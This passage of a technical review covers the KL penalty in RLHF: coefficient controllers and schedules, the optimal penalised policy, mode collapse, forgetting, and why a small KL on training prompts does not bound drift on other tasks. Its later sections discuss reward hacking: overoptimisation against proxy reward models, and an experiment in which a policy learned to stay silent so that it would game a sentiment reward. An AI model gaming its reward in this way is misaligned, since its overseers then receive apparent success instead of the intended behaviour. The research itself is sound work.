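Feedback can also destabilise a run. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained a 125-million-parameter model on conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, using PPO with Ziegler's controller and a starting coefficient of 0.05. The reward rose, but began to fall midway through the run. They attribute the fall to the policy moving so far from the original that the penalty dominated the reward. PPO without the KL term reached a higher reward but drifted much further from the original policy.

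The penalty is β times the KL, and both can be high after an overshoot. For example, if the KL reaches 30 nats against a target of 6 while β is 0.05, the penalty is 1.5. The controller raises β by 2% per update, so if the KL is still 30 nats after 35 updates, the penalty doubles to about 3. The training signal then mostly reflects distance from the reference, and differences in the quality of replies have little effect.

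This is limited evidence against controllers. The comparison used one seed and one small model. Zhu and colleagues were also promoting their own alternative, which trains the policy towards a fixed mixture of the original policy and the estimated benefit of each token. They saw some instability in PPO without the controller too, and found PPO more stable with larger models. In their 6-billion-parameter runs, PPO with the controller controlled drift slightly better than their own method.

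A fixed β can cause a similar problem more gradually. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which trained reasoning models for unusually long, found that the KL term may increasingly dominate the loss as training continues, until the policy barely changes. To prevent this, it periodically restarts the optimiser's internal state and replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, which resets the penalty to zero.

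If each stage of training reaches its optimum, resetting the reference amounts to lowering β. The first stage multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β), up to rescaling, and the second multiplies the result by the same factor. The combined factor is exp(2r/β), which gives the best policy for the original reference with a coefficient of β/2. After i stages, the effective coefficient is β/i. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared resets with a schedule that used β/i directly. The schedule beat a fixed β but did worse than resetting, so real training evidently doesn't match the ideal case. Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets lead the policy to regions where the reward is more accurate and less sensitive to small changes in the policy's behaviour.

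Resets have the same drawback as a damaged SFT reference, because the penalty can't restore skills the policy lost before the reset.

### Schedules and accuracy-based coefficients

Some developers lower β on a fixed schedule instead of in response to feedback. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, used β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps and 0.001 for the next 40, then removed the penalty. With the small model Gemma 4 E4B, this schedule gave 2.09% better accuracy than training with no penalty. Entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.40 to 0.20 under the schedule and to 0.10 without a penalty. The version without a penalty lost its variety within 40 steps and stopped improving, while the scheduled one continued to learn after step 100.

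A weak, temporary penalty can help a model learn the new task, mainly by keeping it from settling too early on one way of answering. But no penalty limited drift from step 80 onward, and the paper's comparison covers only database queries.

Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO*, instead tie β to the model's success on the current batch of problems. If the fraction of correct answers is a, the coefficient is

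β · (tanh(a) + 1) / 2

With their base value of 0.02, the rule sets the penalty coefficient to 0.010 when every answer is wrong, about 0.015 when half are right, and 0.018 when all are right. The reasoning is that a failing model should be able to move away from a reference that can't solve the problems, while a succeeding one should keep what it has learned. Unlike Ziegler's controller, this rule has no KL target and doesn't check whether the policy has drifted too far.

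On its own, the rule raised Qwen3-8B-Base's chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts from 74.04% to 75.16%, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Only AIME 2025 improved, from 63.33% to 73.33%, or from 19 to 22 of its 30 problems. Scores fell on three of the other benchmarks and stayed the same on two. When Lin and colleagues combined the rule with their second change, a new way of choosing training problems, it added only 0.41 points.

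The adaptive coefficient is also always below the fixed baseline of 0.02, so any benefit might come from a weaker penalty rather than from the adaptation. A run with a fixed β of about 0.015 would have helped separate the two explanations. Lin and colleagues want the tighter setting to preserve competence, but they test only mathematics, the subject of the training, so their results can't show whether the model kept its other skills.

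### The penalty as early stopping

An older experiment gives reason to doubt that tuning β achieves anything that stopping sooner would not. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels and optimised policies against the proxies. This let them measure true quality, as the gold model defined it, at every point in a run.

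Gao and colleagues varied the penalty for a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and found that a stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL distance from its starting point. At any given distance, the gold score was the same as without a penalty, so the effect resembled stopping an unpenalised run early. The penalised runs also had a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, so the researchers set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement learning experiments. They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

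If the result holds more widely, β is mostly an indirect way of choosing a final KL. A developer could train without a penalty, save copies of the policy along the way and keep the one with the best human ratings. The best KL might carry over between models better than a coefficient does, since the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. It doesn't carry over between methods, because picking the best of n sampled replies, which also raises the reward, used far less KL than reinforcement learning did. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across algorithms, and note that a small, targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

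This last point also limits what the experiment can show about skills. Two policies at the same KL had similar gold scores on the task they were training for, but they could have lost different other abilities, because a penalty and an early stop need not lead to the same policy. The gold model scored instruction-following replies and did not test old skills separately. The experiment is also four years old, and reasoning models now often train on rewards from automatic checks instead of a learned reward model, so the original problem of a proxy score diverging from true quality takes a different form.

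### What open software does now

Controllers have become less common in open software, a change Lambert traces in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training. The original 2019 code release had Ziegler's controller, and Hugging Face's widely used TRL library still included a class for it, AdaptiveKLController, in version 0.11.4. The developers deleted it when they rewrote the library. Open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, applies a fixed β of 0.05 directly in the loss. Lambert describes current practice as a small fixed coefficient or, in many recipes that train reasoning with automatically checked answers, no KL term.

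Developers can drop the penalty and still measure the drift. Lambert shows a training run of the open model OLMo-2-7B with β = 0 in which the code still logged the KL to the reference. The reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated, which Lambert considers a healthy pattern. Practitioners watch this curve because a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. This check can catch a collapse but is unlikely to catch a moderate loss of skill on tasks the run doesn't train on.

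The lecture also gives the example of TMax, a recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so Lambert and the other developers chose β = 0. The coefficients that companies report for released models also vary, but a fixed coefficient, including zero, is easier to maintain than a controller with its own target, gain and starting value.

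### What the coefficient is tuned on

In all of these cases, developers judged β mainly by results on the task they were training for. Lin and colleagues used mathematics scores, *ReToolSQL* used database queries, and the TMax developers looked at reward and stability. Ouyang and colleagues preferred coefficients between 0.01 and 0.02 for InstructGPT because labelers rated those models best. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the reward's gradient, and judged it by whether replies won comparisons and whether mathematical answers were right.

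Suppose a weaker penalty raises the reward by 2% and lowers translation scores by 5%. Someone who doesn't test translation during tuning will choose the weaker penalty. A controller doesn't fix this, because its KL target is also chosen to suit the training task.

Ziegler's formula does not require the KL to be measured on the training prompts. A developer could instead measure it on translation or arithmetic prompts, or replace it with the drop in a benchmark score, and raise β when either became too large. The correction might be weak, because a larger β would strengthen the penalty only on the prompts in the reinforcement learning run.

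## Theory: what the penalty keeps and drops on the prompts it sees

The effect of the KL penalty on the prompts in the reinforcement learning run has an exact mathematical description, which applies to the policy that fully optimises the penalised objective. Real runs only approach this policy. The description also explains how a behaviour that the reference policy shows only occasionally can disappear while the reward and the logged KL both look normal.

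### The policy that training aims for

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The best policy, which the last section described in words, is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For any policy π, writing out the reverse KL to π* gives

KL(π || π*) = KL(π || π_ref) − (1/β) · E_π[r] + log Z

and multiplying by β and rearranging gives

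E_π[r] − β · KL(π || π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π || π*)

The left side is the penalised objective. On the right, β log Z is the same for every policy, and the KL is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy. In the earlier three-reply example with β = 1, π* gives reply A a probability of 0.73 and has an objective of 0.620, while the trained probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an objective of 0.615.

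Both *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) give this proof and conclude that penalised reinforcement learning amounts to moving the policy towards a fixed target, π*, with distance measured by reverse KL. If a network can't represent π* exactly, the best policy it can learn is the one with the smallest reverse KL to π*. What the penalty preserves therefore depends on what π* contains and on how close the network can get to it.

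### How far a small reward gap moves the odds

Dividing the probability of one reply under π* by that of another cancels Z and leaves

log( π*(a)/π*(b) ) = log( π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β

An exponential is never zero, so every reply that the reference can produce keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on one or a few kinds of reply and loses the rest. The guarantee is very weak at the coefficients people use. With β = 0.02, a reward gap of 0.1 shifts the odds between two replies by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

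Suppose the reference shows some behaviour in 1% of its replies to a prompt, and the reward model scores that behaviour 0.1 below the alternatives.

| β | Shift in the odds | How often π* shows the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 1 reply in 110 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 times | 1 in 270 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 times | 1 in 730 |
| 0.02 | 148 times | 1 in 14,700 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 times | 1 in 2.2 million |

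At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the shift is a factor of more than 10⁴³, and the behaviour effectively disappears.

Whether a gap of 0.1 is large depends on the reward. With the standardised rewards and the β of 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used, scoring a tenth of a standard deviation lower would cut a reply's odds by a factor of about 28 at the optimum. Reward models are surely often wrong by that much. The table also assumes that the penalty is summed over tokens. Averaging the penalty but not the reward over a 500-token reply would make a coefficient of 0.05 act like 0.0001.

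Real runs usually stop before they reach π*, so the actual shifts are smaller than these. This partial protection comes from stopping early, not from the penalty.

### What it costs to drop a rare skill

Suppose the reference policy answers a type of geometry problem with algebra 99% of the time and by reasoning from a diagram 1% of the time. If training removes the diagram method and keeps the relative probabilities of the other replies the same, each remaining reply becomes 1/0.99 times as likely. The reverse KL is then −ln(0.99), or about 0.010 nats. The forward KL is infinite, because the policy gives zero probability to replies that the reference sometimes produces.

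| Share of replies using a diagram | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unchanged) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.0015 | 0.0019 |
| 0.1% | 0.0067 | 0.014 |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.036 |
| 0 | 0.010 | infinite |

Reverse KL weights each reply by how often the trained policy produces it, so a method that has almost vanished has almost no weight. The KL penalty for losing a behaviour with reference share s is at most −ln(1 − s), which is roughly s when s is small. At β = 0.05, removing the diagram method lowers the objective by about 0.0005, so even a tiny gain in average reward can offset it.

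People call reverse KL *mode-seeking* because a policy can concentrate on some of the replies that the reference favours and drop others with little penalty. In the standard account, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) repeats, minimising reverse KL pushes a policy onto a single mode of its target, while minimising forward KL would make it cover all the modes.

The logged KL is unlikely to reveal the loss of the diagram method. The KL is a thousandth of the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful text. The code also estimates it from the policy's own replies, and once only 0.01% of replies use the diagram method, a batch of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing any.

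The loss doesn't show up in average scores either. If diagrams score 0.1 below algebra, dropping them raises the average reward by 0.001. On a problem that only a diagram can solve, the chance of success in one attempt falls from 1% to 0.01%, which hardly affects a benchmark that grades one answer per question. But the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 63% to 1%. Dymetman describes this pattern in models trained with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong. Accuracy on one attempt rises, but the chance of solving a problem within many attempts falls, sometimes below the base model's.

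Averaging over prompts hides losses in the same way. If 1% of the training prompts are translation requests and the policy diverges from the reference by 5 nats on those alone, the average KL rises by only 0.05 nats.

### What a strong penalty costs in learning

A larger β would protect rare behaviours better, but it also keeps the policy from learning. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives how much, for a reward of 1 for a correct reply and 0 for an incorrect one. Let q be the reference's share of correct replies to a prompt and z the policy's. The reverse KL splits into three parts:

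KL(π || π_ref) = [ z ln(z/q) + (1−z) ln((1−z)/(1−q)) ] + z · KL among correct replies + (1−z) · KL among incorrect replies

The last two parts compare how the policy and the reference divide their probability within each group. The reward depends only on z, so the best policy makes both parts zero by keeping the reference's proportions within each group. That leaves one number to choose, and setting the derivative of z − β[ … ] to zero gives

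ln( z/(1−z) ) = ln( q/(1−q) ) + 1/β

or z = σ(logit q + 1/β), where logit q is the log odds ln(q/(1−q)) and σ is again the logistic function. If the reference is right 30% of the time and β = 0.5, the best policy under the penalty is right only about 76% of the time, even with unlimited training. The paper derives a similar formula for a forward KL penalty.

| β | Reverse KL, q = 0.3 | Forward KL, q = 0.3 | Reverse KL, q = 0.001 |
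|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | above 0.9999 | 0.97 | above 0.9999 |

The penalty limits improvement mostly on hard prompts. At β = 0.5, a model that starts at one correct reply in a thousand can't get past about seven in a thousand. Liu and colleagues' GRPO result points in the same direction, since a coefficient of 0.5 prevented most of the gain, but the formula doesn't apply to it exactly because GRPO rescales rewards.

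At β = 0.05, the reverse KL penalty barely reduces accuracy at the optimum, so the formula gives little reason to object to the small coefficients in common use. But the factor exp(1/β) that removes wrong answers also removes anything else that the reward scores lower. When the reverse KL penalty applies to all replies, β can't be set separately for wrong answers and for those other things.

The paper's proposed remedy, CoKL, penalises only changes in the proportions among correct replies. The best policy is then always correct and uses the reference's correct methods in their original proportions, whatever the value of β. CoKL also did better in the paper's tests on small Qwen3 models. But it relies on the training run's correctness check, so it does not protect features of a reply that the check ignores, such as a clear explanation.

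### Does the objective itself cause collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective itself produces a loss of variety, so better optimisation wouldn't prevent it. They note that the usual explanation, mode-seeking, applies when the model is too simple to match its target. For example, a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks has to sit on one peak under reverse KL or stretch across both under forward KL. A flexible model can match both peaks, and minimising either divergence then gives the same result. The shape of π* therefore matters more than the direction of the KL.

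They define a solution as multimodal if all high-reward replies have high probability, and π* often isn't multimodal, for two reasons. When rewards differ slightly and β is small, the best-scoring reply gets nearly all the probability, as in the table of odds. When correct replies all earn the same reward, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference. A correct method that was a hundred times rarer than another stays a hundred times rarer, and lowering β doesn't change that.

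When one reply has the higher reward and another has the higher reference probability, β determines which is more likely. In one small simulation, one mode has a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference, and the other has a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Above that value, the mode with the higher reference probability is more likely, and below it, the mode with the higher reward is.

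Existing skills are at risk when rewards are unequal. When rewards are equal, a skill survives in the sense that it stays as common as it was relative to the alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues count the equal-reward case as a failure because they want the policy to find and use rare solutions, which is a more ambitious goal than retention. Their fix, MARA, adds a bonus to correct replies that the reference rarely produces. With β = 0.05, a correct reply ten times rarer than the most common one gets a bonus of 0.05 · ln 10, about 0.12, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum. This increases variety but moves the policy away from the reference's original mix.

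The direction of the penalty still matters for rare behaviours, even in a fully flexible model. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a forward KL penalty the best policy is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here the probability of a low-scoring reply shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially in 1/β. Take the behaviour with a 1% share and a reward 0.1 below the rest again. At β = 0.02, a forward KL penalty leaves it in about 1 reply in 600, against 1 in 14,700 for reverse KL. At β = 0.001, forward KL still leaves it in about 1 reply in 10,000, while reverse KL has effectively erased it. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that forward KL doesn't guarantee that every good reply is common, but it is much better at keeping a disfavoured reply from disappearing.

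### When training misses the optimum

Dymetman reads the equal-reward case more hopefully. With no penalty, every policy that always answers correctly earns the same reward, whether it uses one solution or a thousand. Any penalty, however small, breaks the tie in favour of the policy closest to the reference. That policy is the reference restricted to its correct replies, and π* approaches it as β approaches zero. In theory, then, a tiny β is enough to preserve every correct method in its original proportion to the others.

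The result depends on the network being able to represent that policy, and Dymetman argues that in practice it usually can't. For example, suppose three of five possible replies are correct, and the reference gives these three probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. Restricted to correct replies, the reference would give them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Suppose also that the network can reach only one of two policies. One is 93% correct and keeps almost exactly these proportions. The other is 98% correct but puts 88% of its probability on a single reply. The second has the higher objective when β is below about 0.064, so at 0.05 the objective already favours the policy that has nearly collapsed, and lowering β further strengthens that preference.

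An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that training also falls short for other reasons. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Since the rewards are equal, π* keeps the base model's ratio between the two numbers. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. In most it was 1, which the base model already favoured. In the others it must have been 2, which π* would never favour, so at least those runs collapsed because of how training proceeded, not because of its target.

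*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) proposes a mechanism for collapse, using a simplified model that has no KL penalty and gives each way of answering its own adjustable score. If one correct method starts out more likely than every other, training drives its probability to 1, even though the reward doesn't favour it over other correct methods. This happens because the more common method appears in more samples and so gets reinforced more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising expected reward, and argues that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to succeed. With a small β, the penalty is probably too weak to stop a collapse that has already started.

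It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary chat. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended questions. The average number of distinct answers was 4.01 for the base model, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after RLOO, a similar algorithm, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning fell more clearly, from 0.220 to about 0.19, while variety in wording rose.

### Planning: a capable base model makes the difference

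*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies both sides of the trade-off in one setting. It treats planning as finding a path through a network of points. The model outputs one point at a time and earns a reward of 1 if the whole path is valid. The analysis assumes that the model's choice of next point depends only on its current position and the destination.

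Under that assumption they prove that, without a KL penalty, variety keeps falling even after the model has become perfectly accurate. In expectation, each further update moves its choices away from an even spread over the valid next steps. With the penalty, training settles at a point where each step k either has probability zero or satisfies

probability of k ∝ base model's probability of k · exp( p_k/β )

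where p_k is the chance that a path through k turns out to be valid. This is the closed-form optimum again, applied to single steps.

Wang and colleagues call the penalty double-edged because it preserves variety when the base model is already capable and limits progress when it isn't. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a step certain to succeed over one certain to fail by e⁵, or about 148. If the base model gives two good steps probabilities of 60% and 30% and a bad one 10%, the trained model keeps the good steps in their 2-to-1 ratio and takes the bad one less than 0.1% of the time. If the base model gives the only good step a probability of 0.1%, the trained model still takes it only 13% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why some papers find the penalty helpful and others harmful.

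A test of the theory used a very small transformer, with one layer and one attention head, to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% training accuracy but ended up producing only one path for each pair of start and destination, and its accuracy on new pairs fell as the variety disappeared. With the penalty, it kept many paths but was less accurate in training, and a larger β strengthened both effects.

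The theorem allows a step's probability to be zero, although π* gives some probability to every step the base model could take. Training learns only from steps the policy actually takes, so once a step's probability reaches zero, no sample can bring it back. Training can therefore settle at a policy that has lost a behaviour π* would keep.

### Old and new behaviour in a two-mode model

In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove that reverse KL avoids forgetting and that supervised training on new data causes it, which sounds like the opposite of GX-Chen and colleagues' conclusion. Their setup, which Chen and colleagues had used for a simulation in 2025, has two modes, one for old behaviour and one for new. Ideally, the old mode gets a share α and the new mode 1 − α. The trained model can represent both modes perfectly,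 and training determines the share w that it gives to the old one.

Suppose first that the modes don't overlap at all. Supervised training on new data alone minimises forward KL from the new data to the model, which comes to

ln( 1/(1−w) )

plus a term for how well the model fits the new mode. This grows with w, so the minimum is at w = 0. The model loses the old behaviour completely even though it could represent it perfectly, because every bit of probability on the old mode is probability taken away from the training data. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove the same result for overlapping modes.

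For reinforcement learning they minimise the reverse KL from the model to the ideal mixture:

w ln( w/α ) + (1−w) ln( (1−w)/(1−α) )

plus terms for how well the model fits each mode. The minimum is at w = α, so the old behaviour keeps its full share. They also check whether learning the new mode distorts the old one. For bell-shaped modes, the force on an already correct old mode depends on how often its samples could pass for samples from the new one. With equal shares, the bound on that probability is about 0.6% when the modes are 6 standard deviations apart and about two in a million at 10. This suggests that reinforcement learning is least likely to damage skills that look very different from the new task.

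Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan assume that the ideal mixture already contains the old behaviour. In RLHF the target is π*, and how much old behaviour it contains depends on the reward and β. Suppose the reference divides its replies equally between an old and a new way of responding, and the reward model scores the old way 0.1 lower. The share of the old way in π* is then 27% at β = 0.1, 12% at β = 0.05 and 0.7% at β = 0.02. Minimising reverse KL to the last of these targets would reproduce the 0.7% share. Both papers can therefore be right. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that reverse KL reaches a target that retains old skills, while GX-Chen and colleagues show that the usual reward and coefficient often produce a target that doesn't.

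Some of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's own results support this reading. They analyse TTT-Discover, which keeps training a model while it searches for a solution to one hard problem. If its KL penalty to a fixed reference is too weak, the model collapses onto the higher-reward mode. They also find that OAPL can only preserve or reweight modes that its frozen reference policy already has. Its target is that reference reweighted by an exponential of the reward, much like π*.

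The contrast between supervised and reinforcement learning in this model also comes mostly from whether their targets include the old behaviour, and less from the direction of the KL. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if a fraction λ of the supervised training data consists of old examples, supervised training keeps the old mode at exactly λ. Reverse KL to a target with only new behaviour would be infinite unless w = 0, so minimizing it would eliminate the old mode, just as supervised training does when λ = 0.

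The optimal policy keeps the old mode, but the pull back towards it can be weak. If the old mode's share of the target is 1%, losing it completely moves the policy only 0.010 nats from the target, the same as losing the diagram method. Sampling adds to the problem. If the old mode's share has fallen to 0.1%, a batch of 64 replies has a 94% chance of containing no example of it, and the update is then based only on the new behaviour.

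Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call this old-mode starvation, and suggest mixing a small fraction of old samples into each batch so that training regularly measures the old behaviour. With 5% old samples, the chance that a batch of 64 contains none falls below 4%. Weighting each sample to correct for the mixing keeps the target the same, and no weight exceeds 1/0.95.

Their model also has no prompts. Its old and new behaviour are two parts of one distribution, so the KL always covers both. In an RLHF run, the KL covers old behaviour only if it appears in replies to the training prompts.

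## Why a small KL on the training prompts does not bound drift on other tasks

The KL penalty limits the policy's drift from the reference policy only on the prompts used in the reinforcement learning run. Whether the model keeps its existing skills depends on its drift on prompts from tasks it could already do. These two amounts of drift can differ greatly, so a developer who logs only the KL on training prompts has no guarantee about the KL on those other tasks.

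### What the average leaves out

If every prompt in a run is a mathematics problem in English, a policy could match the reference exactly on all of them and still write gibberish whenever someone asks for a French translation. Its KL on the training prompts would be zero, so the penalty would be zero for any β and the logged KL curve would be flat. Real networks are unlikely to change this selectively, because the same weights produce both kinds of reply, but the penalty does not prevent it.

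Mixing old-task prompts into the run helps less than one might hope. If they make up a share w of the training prompts, the average KL is at least w times the KL on those prompts, since KL is never negative anywhere. Therefore

prior-task KL ≤ training-prompt KL / w

If the old task makes up 1% of the training prompts and the KL averages 10 nats over all of them, the KL on the old task could be as high as 1,000 nats. Over a 500-token reply that is 2 nats per token, enough for the policy to write text that the reference would essentially never produce. Raising the old task's share to 20% lowers the limit to 50 nats, but every answer could still change.

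The same reasoning applies to old tasks whose prompts only resemble the training prompts. Let c be the largest factor by which any prompt is more common in the old task than in the run. Then the KL on the old task is at most c times the KL on the training prompts. If the old task includes prompts that never appear in the run, c is infinite and this gives no limit on the KL there.

Image classification researchers met this problem about a decade ago. *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) describes a way to teach a network a new task without keeping the old images. It records the original network's old-task outputs on the new images, then trains the network to keep producing them. Like the KL penalty, this holds old behaviour fixed on new inputs. In *Encoder Based Lifelong Learning* (2017), Rannen Triki, Aljundi and colleagues pointed out that the method should work well when the old and new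 images are related, but that there is "no direct guarantee" otherwise.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make the corresponding argument about GRPO for models that handle both images and text. They conclude that the usual KL penalty can substitute for KL measured on earlier tasks only if the new and old prompts have similar distributions. In their training runs, the penalty didn't reliably reduce forgetting.

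### A bound that does hold

Luo and colleagues prove that drift on the old task's own prompts does limit the loss:

| old score − new score | ≤ B · √( (H/2) · D )

The scores are the expected rewards on the old task before and after the new training. B is the largest possible difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt, so it is 1 when replies are scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. H is the maximum reply length in tokens, and D is the mean per-token KL(old policy || new policy) over replies sampled from the old policy on the old task's prompts. In RLHF, the old policy would be the reference.

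To prove this, fix one old-task prompt and write P and Q for the old and new policies' distributions over replies to it. Their total variation distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

This is the share of probability that has moved from some replies to others. Moving probability from one reply to another changes the reward by at most B, so the expected reward changes by at most B · TV(P, Q). A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then relates total variation to KL:

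TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P || Q) / 2 )

In the earlier three-reply example, the total variation distance is 0.2, close to the limit of 0.214 that the inequality gives for a forward KL of 0.092 nats.

Next, we average over prompts. By Jensen's inequality, an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so the average KL can go under the root. The chain rule then splits the KL between whole replies into per-token KLs, this time along the old policy's prefixes. These H terms have mean D, so they sum to H · D, and substituting this sum gives the bound.

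The bound is only informative when the drift is very small.

| Reply length H | Mean per-token KL D | Total KL per reply | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.01 | 5 nats | 1.58B |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 nat | 0.71B |
| 500 | 0.0001 | 0.05 nats | 0.16B |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 nats | 0.07B |

A loss can never exceed B, so the bound in the first row is uninformative. The bound is informative only when the total KL is below 2 nats.

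A cleverer proof wouldn't help much, because a bound based on KL has to allow for the worst case, and 5 nats can destroy a skill. If the old policy always gets an answer right and all 5 nats come from the one token that decides the result, accuracy drops from 100% to under 1%. The same 5 nats could also be harmless. If the new policy has only stopped opening its replies with a phrase the old policy often used, accuracy might not change at all.

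The usual RLHF penalty is reverse KL, while Luo and colleagues' bound uses forward KL, but this difference is not why the penalty fails to bound drift on other tasks. Total variation is symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality bounds it using either KL. *TMS* (2026), which proposes a method for supervised fine-tuning, proves a similar bound with KL(trained model || base model), also averaged over the held-out task's own prompts. Its constant is twice as large as Pinsker's inequality requires.

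Even when the training prompts include some from an old task, a KL low enough to guarantee retention on that task can prevent the model from learning the new one. Suppose 1% of the training prompts come from the old task, and a developer wants a guarantee that accuracy on it falls by no more than 10 points. The KL on the old task would have to be at most 0.02 nats, so the KL averaged over all training prompts would have to be at most 0.0002 nats. Raising accuracy on the new task from 30% to 80% requires a KL of at least 0.53 nats on the new prompts.

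### What a small KL from an imitator allows

Even on the right prompts, KL measures only how far the policy is from the reference, and the reference itself may produce outputs that nobody wants. The base model imitates the people who wrote its training text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy with a small KL from such an imitator can still behave very differently from those people.

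Part of the reason is that KL divergence, unlike a distance, does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose people never take a certain action, and a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of 1%. The KL from the people to the imitator, which is the direction that pretraining minimises, is only 0.010 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL from it but infinite KL from the people, because it sometimes takes that action.

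Cohen and colleagues then analyse an idealised imitator, a weighted mixture of every computable hypothesis about how people act, in which shorter programs get more weight. For any hypothesis in the mixture, a slightly longer program behaves identically until some simple event first happens, and then does whatever earns the most reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so if the second program is n bits longer, its weight stays at least 2⁻ⁿ times that of the first.

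Because of this leftover weight, a policy that switches to pursuing reward after the event adds only about n · ln 2 nats to the KL, or about 7 nats when n is 10. This increase happens once and doesn't grow with how long the policy keeps pursuing reward. More training data barely raises it, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model from 2023. The trained policy played a teacher in a conversation, and the unmodified base model played the student. The reward was a small sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. They first tried a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient, but either the reward outweighed the penalty or the policy learned nothing. They then capped the total KL at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

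The teacher learned to say nothing, because its silence tended to produce silence from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5. The policy used most of its KL allowance in the first few turns to establish this pattern, and continuing it then added very little KL. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the base model's over those with a 10-nat cap 84.7% of the time, and over those with a 20-nat cap 88.7% of the time.

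Ten nats over 256 tokens is about 0.04 nats per token, which looks small. Cohen and colleagues note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and consider it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. Silent turns were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same cap on total KL, although the KL per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL instead of KL per token.

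This is suggestive evidence from a small number of runs, and one of the four runs at 10 nats was left out because the policy hadn't learned to earn much reward. According to the paper, the models were too weak to test the theory directly. A policy that goes silent as a teacher also hasn't necessarily lost the ability to teach, since it might still answer well in a different setting. But the earlier formula for dropping a behaviour, −ln(1 − s), applies to ordinary skills too. Always getting a question wrong requires a KL of only 2.3 nats if the reference answers it correctly 90% of the time, and 6.9 nats if it does so 99.9% of the time, so a cap of 10 nats on that prompt would permit either failure.

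Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL to a limit on total variation, because a finite KL prevents the policy from taking actions that the reference gives zero probability. They propose replacing the reference with an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and that asks for help when the hypotheses disagree. They prove that, with high probability, a policy that stays close to this imitator also stays close to the people it imitates. When they wrote the paper, nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator for a language model.

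### How shared weights carry drift between tasks

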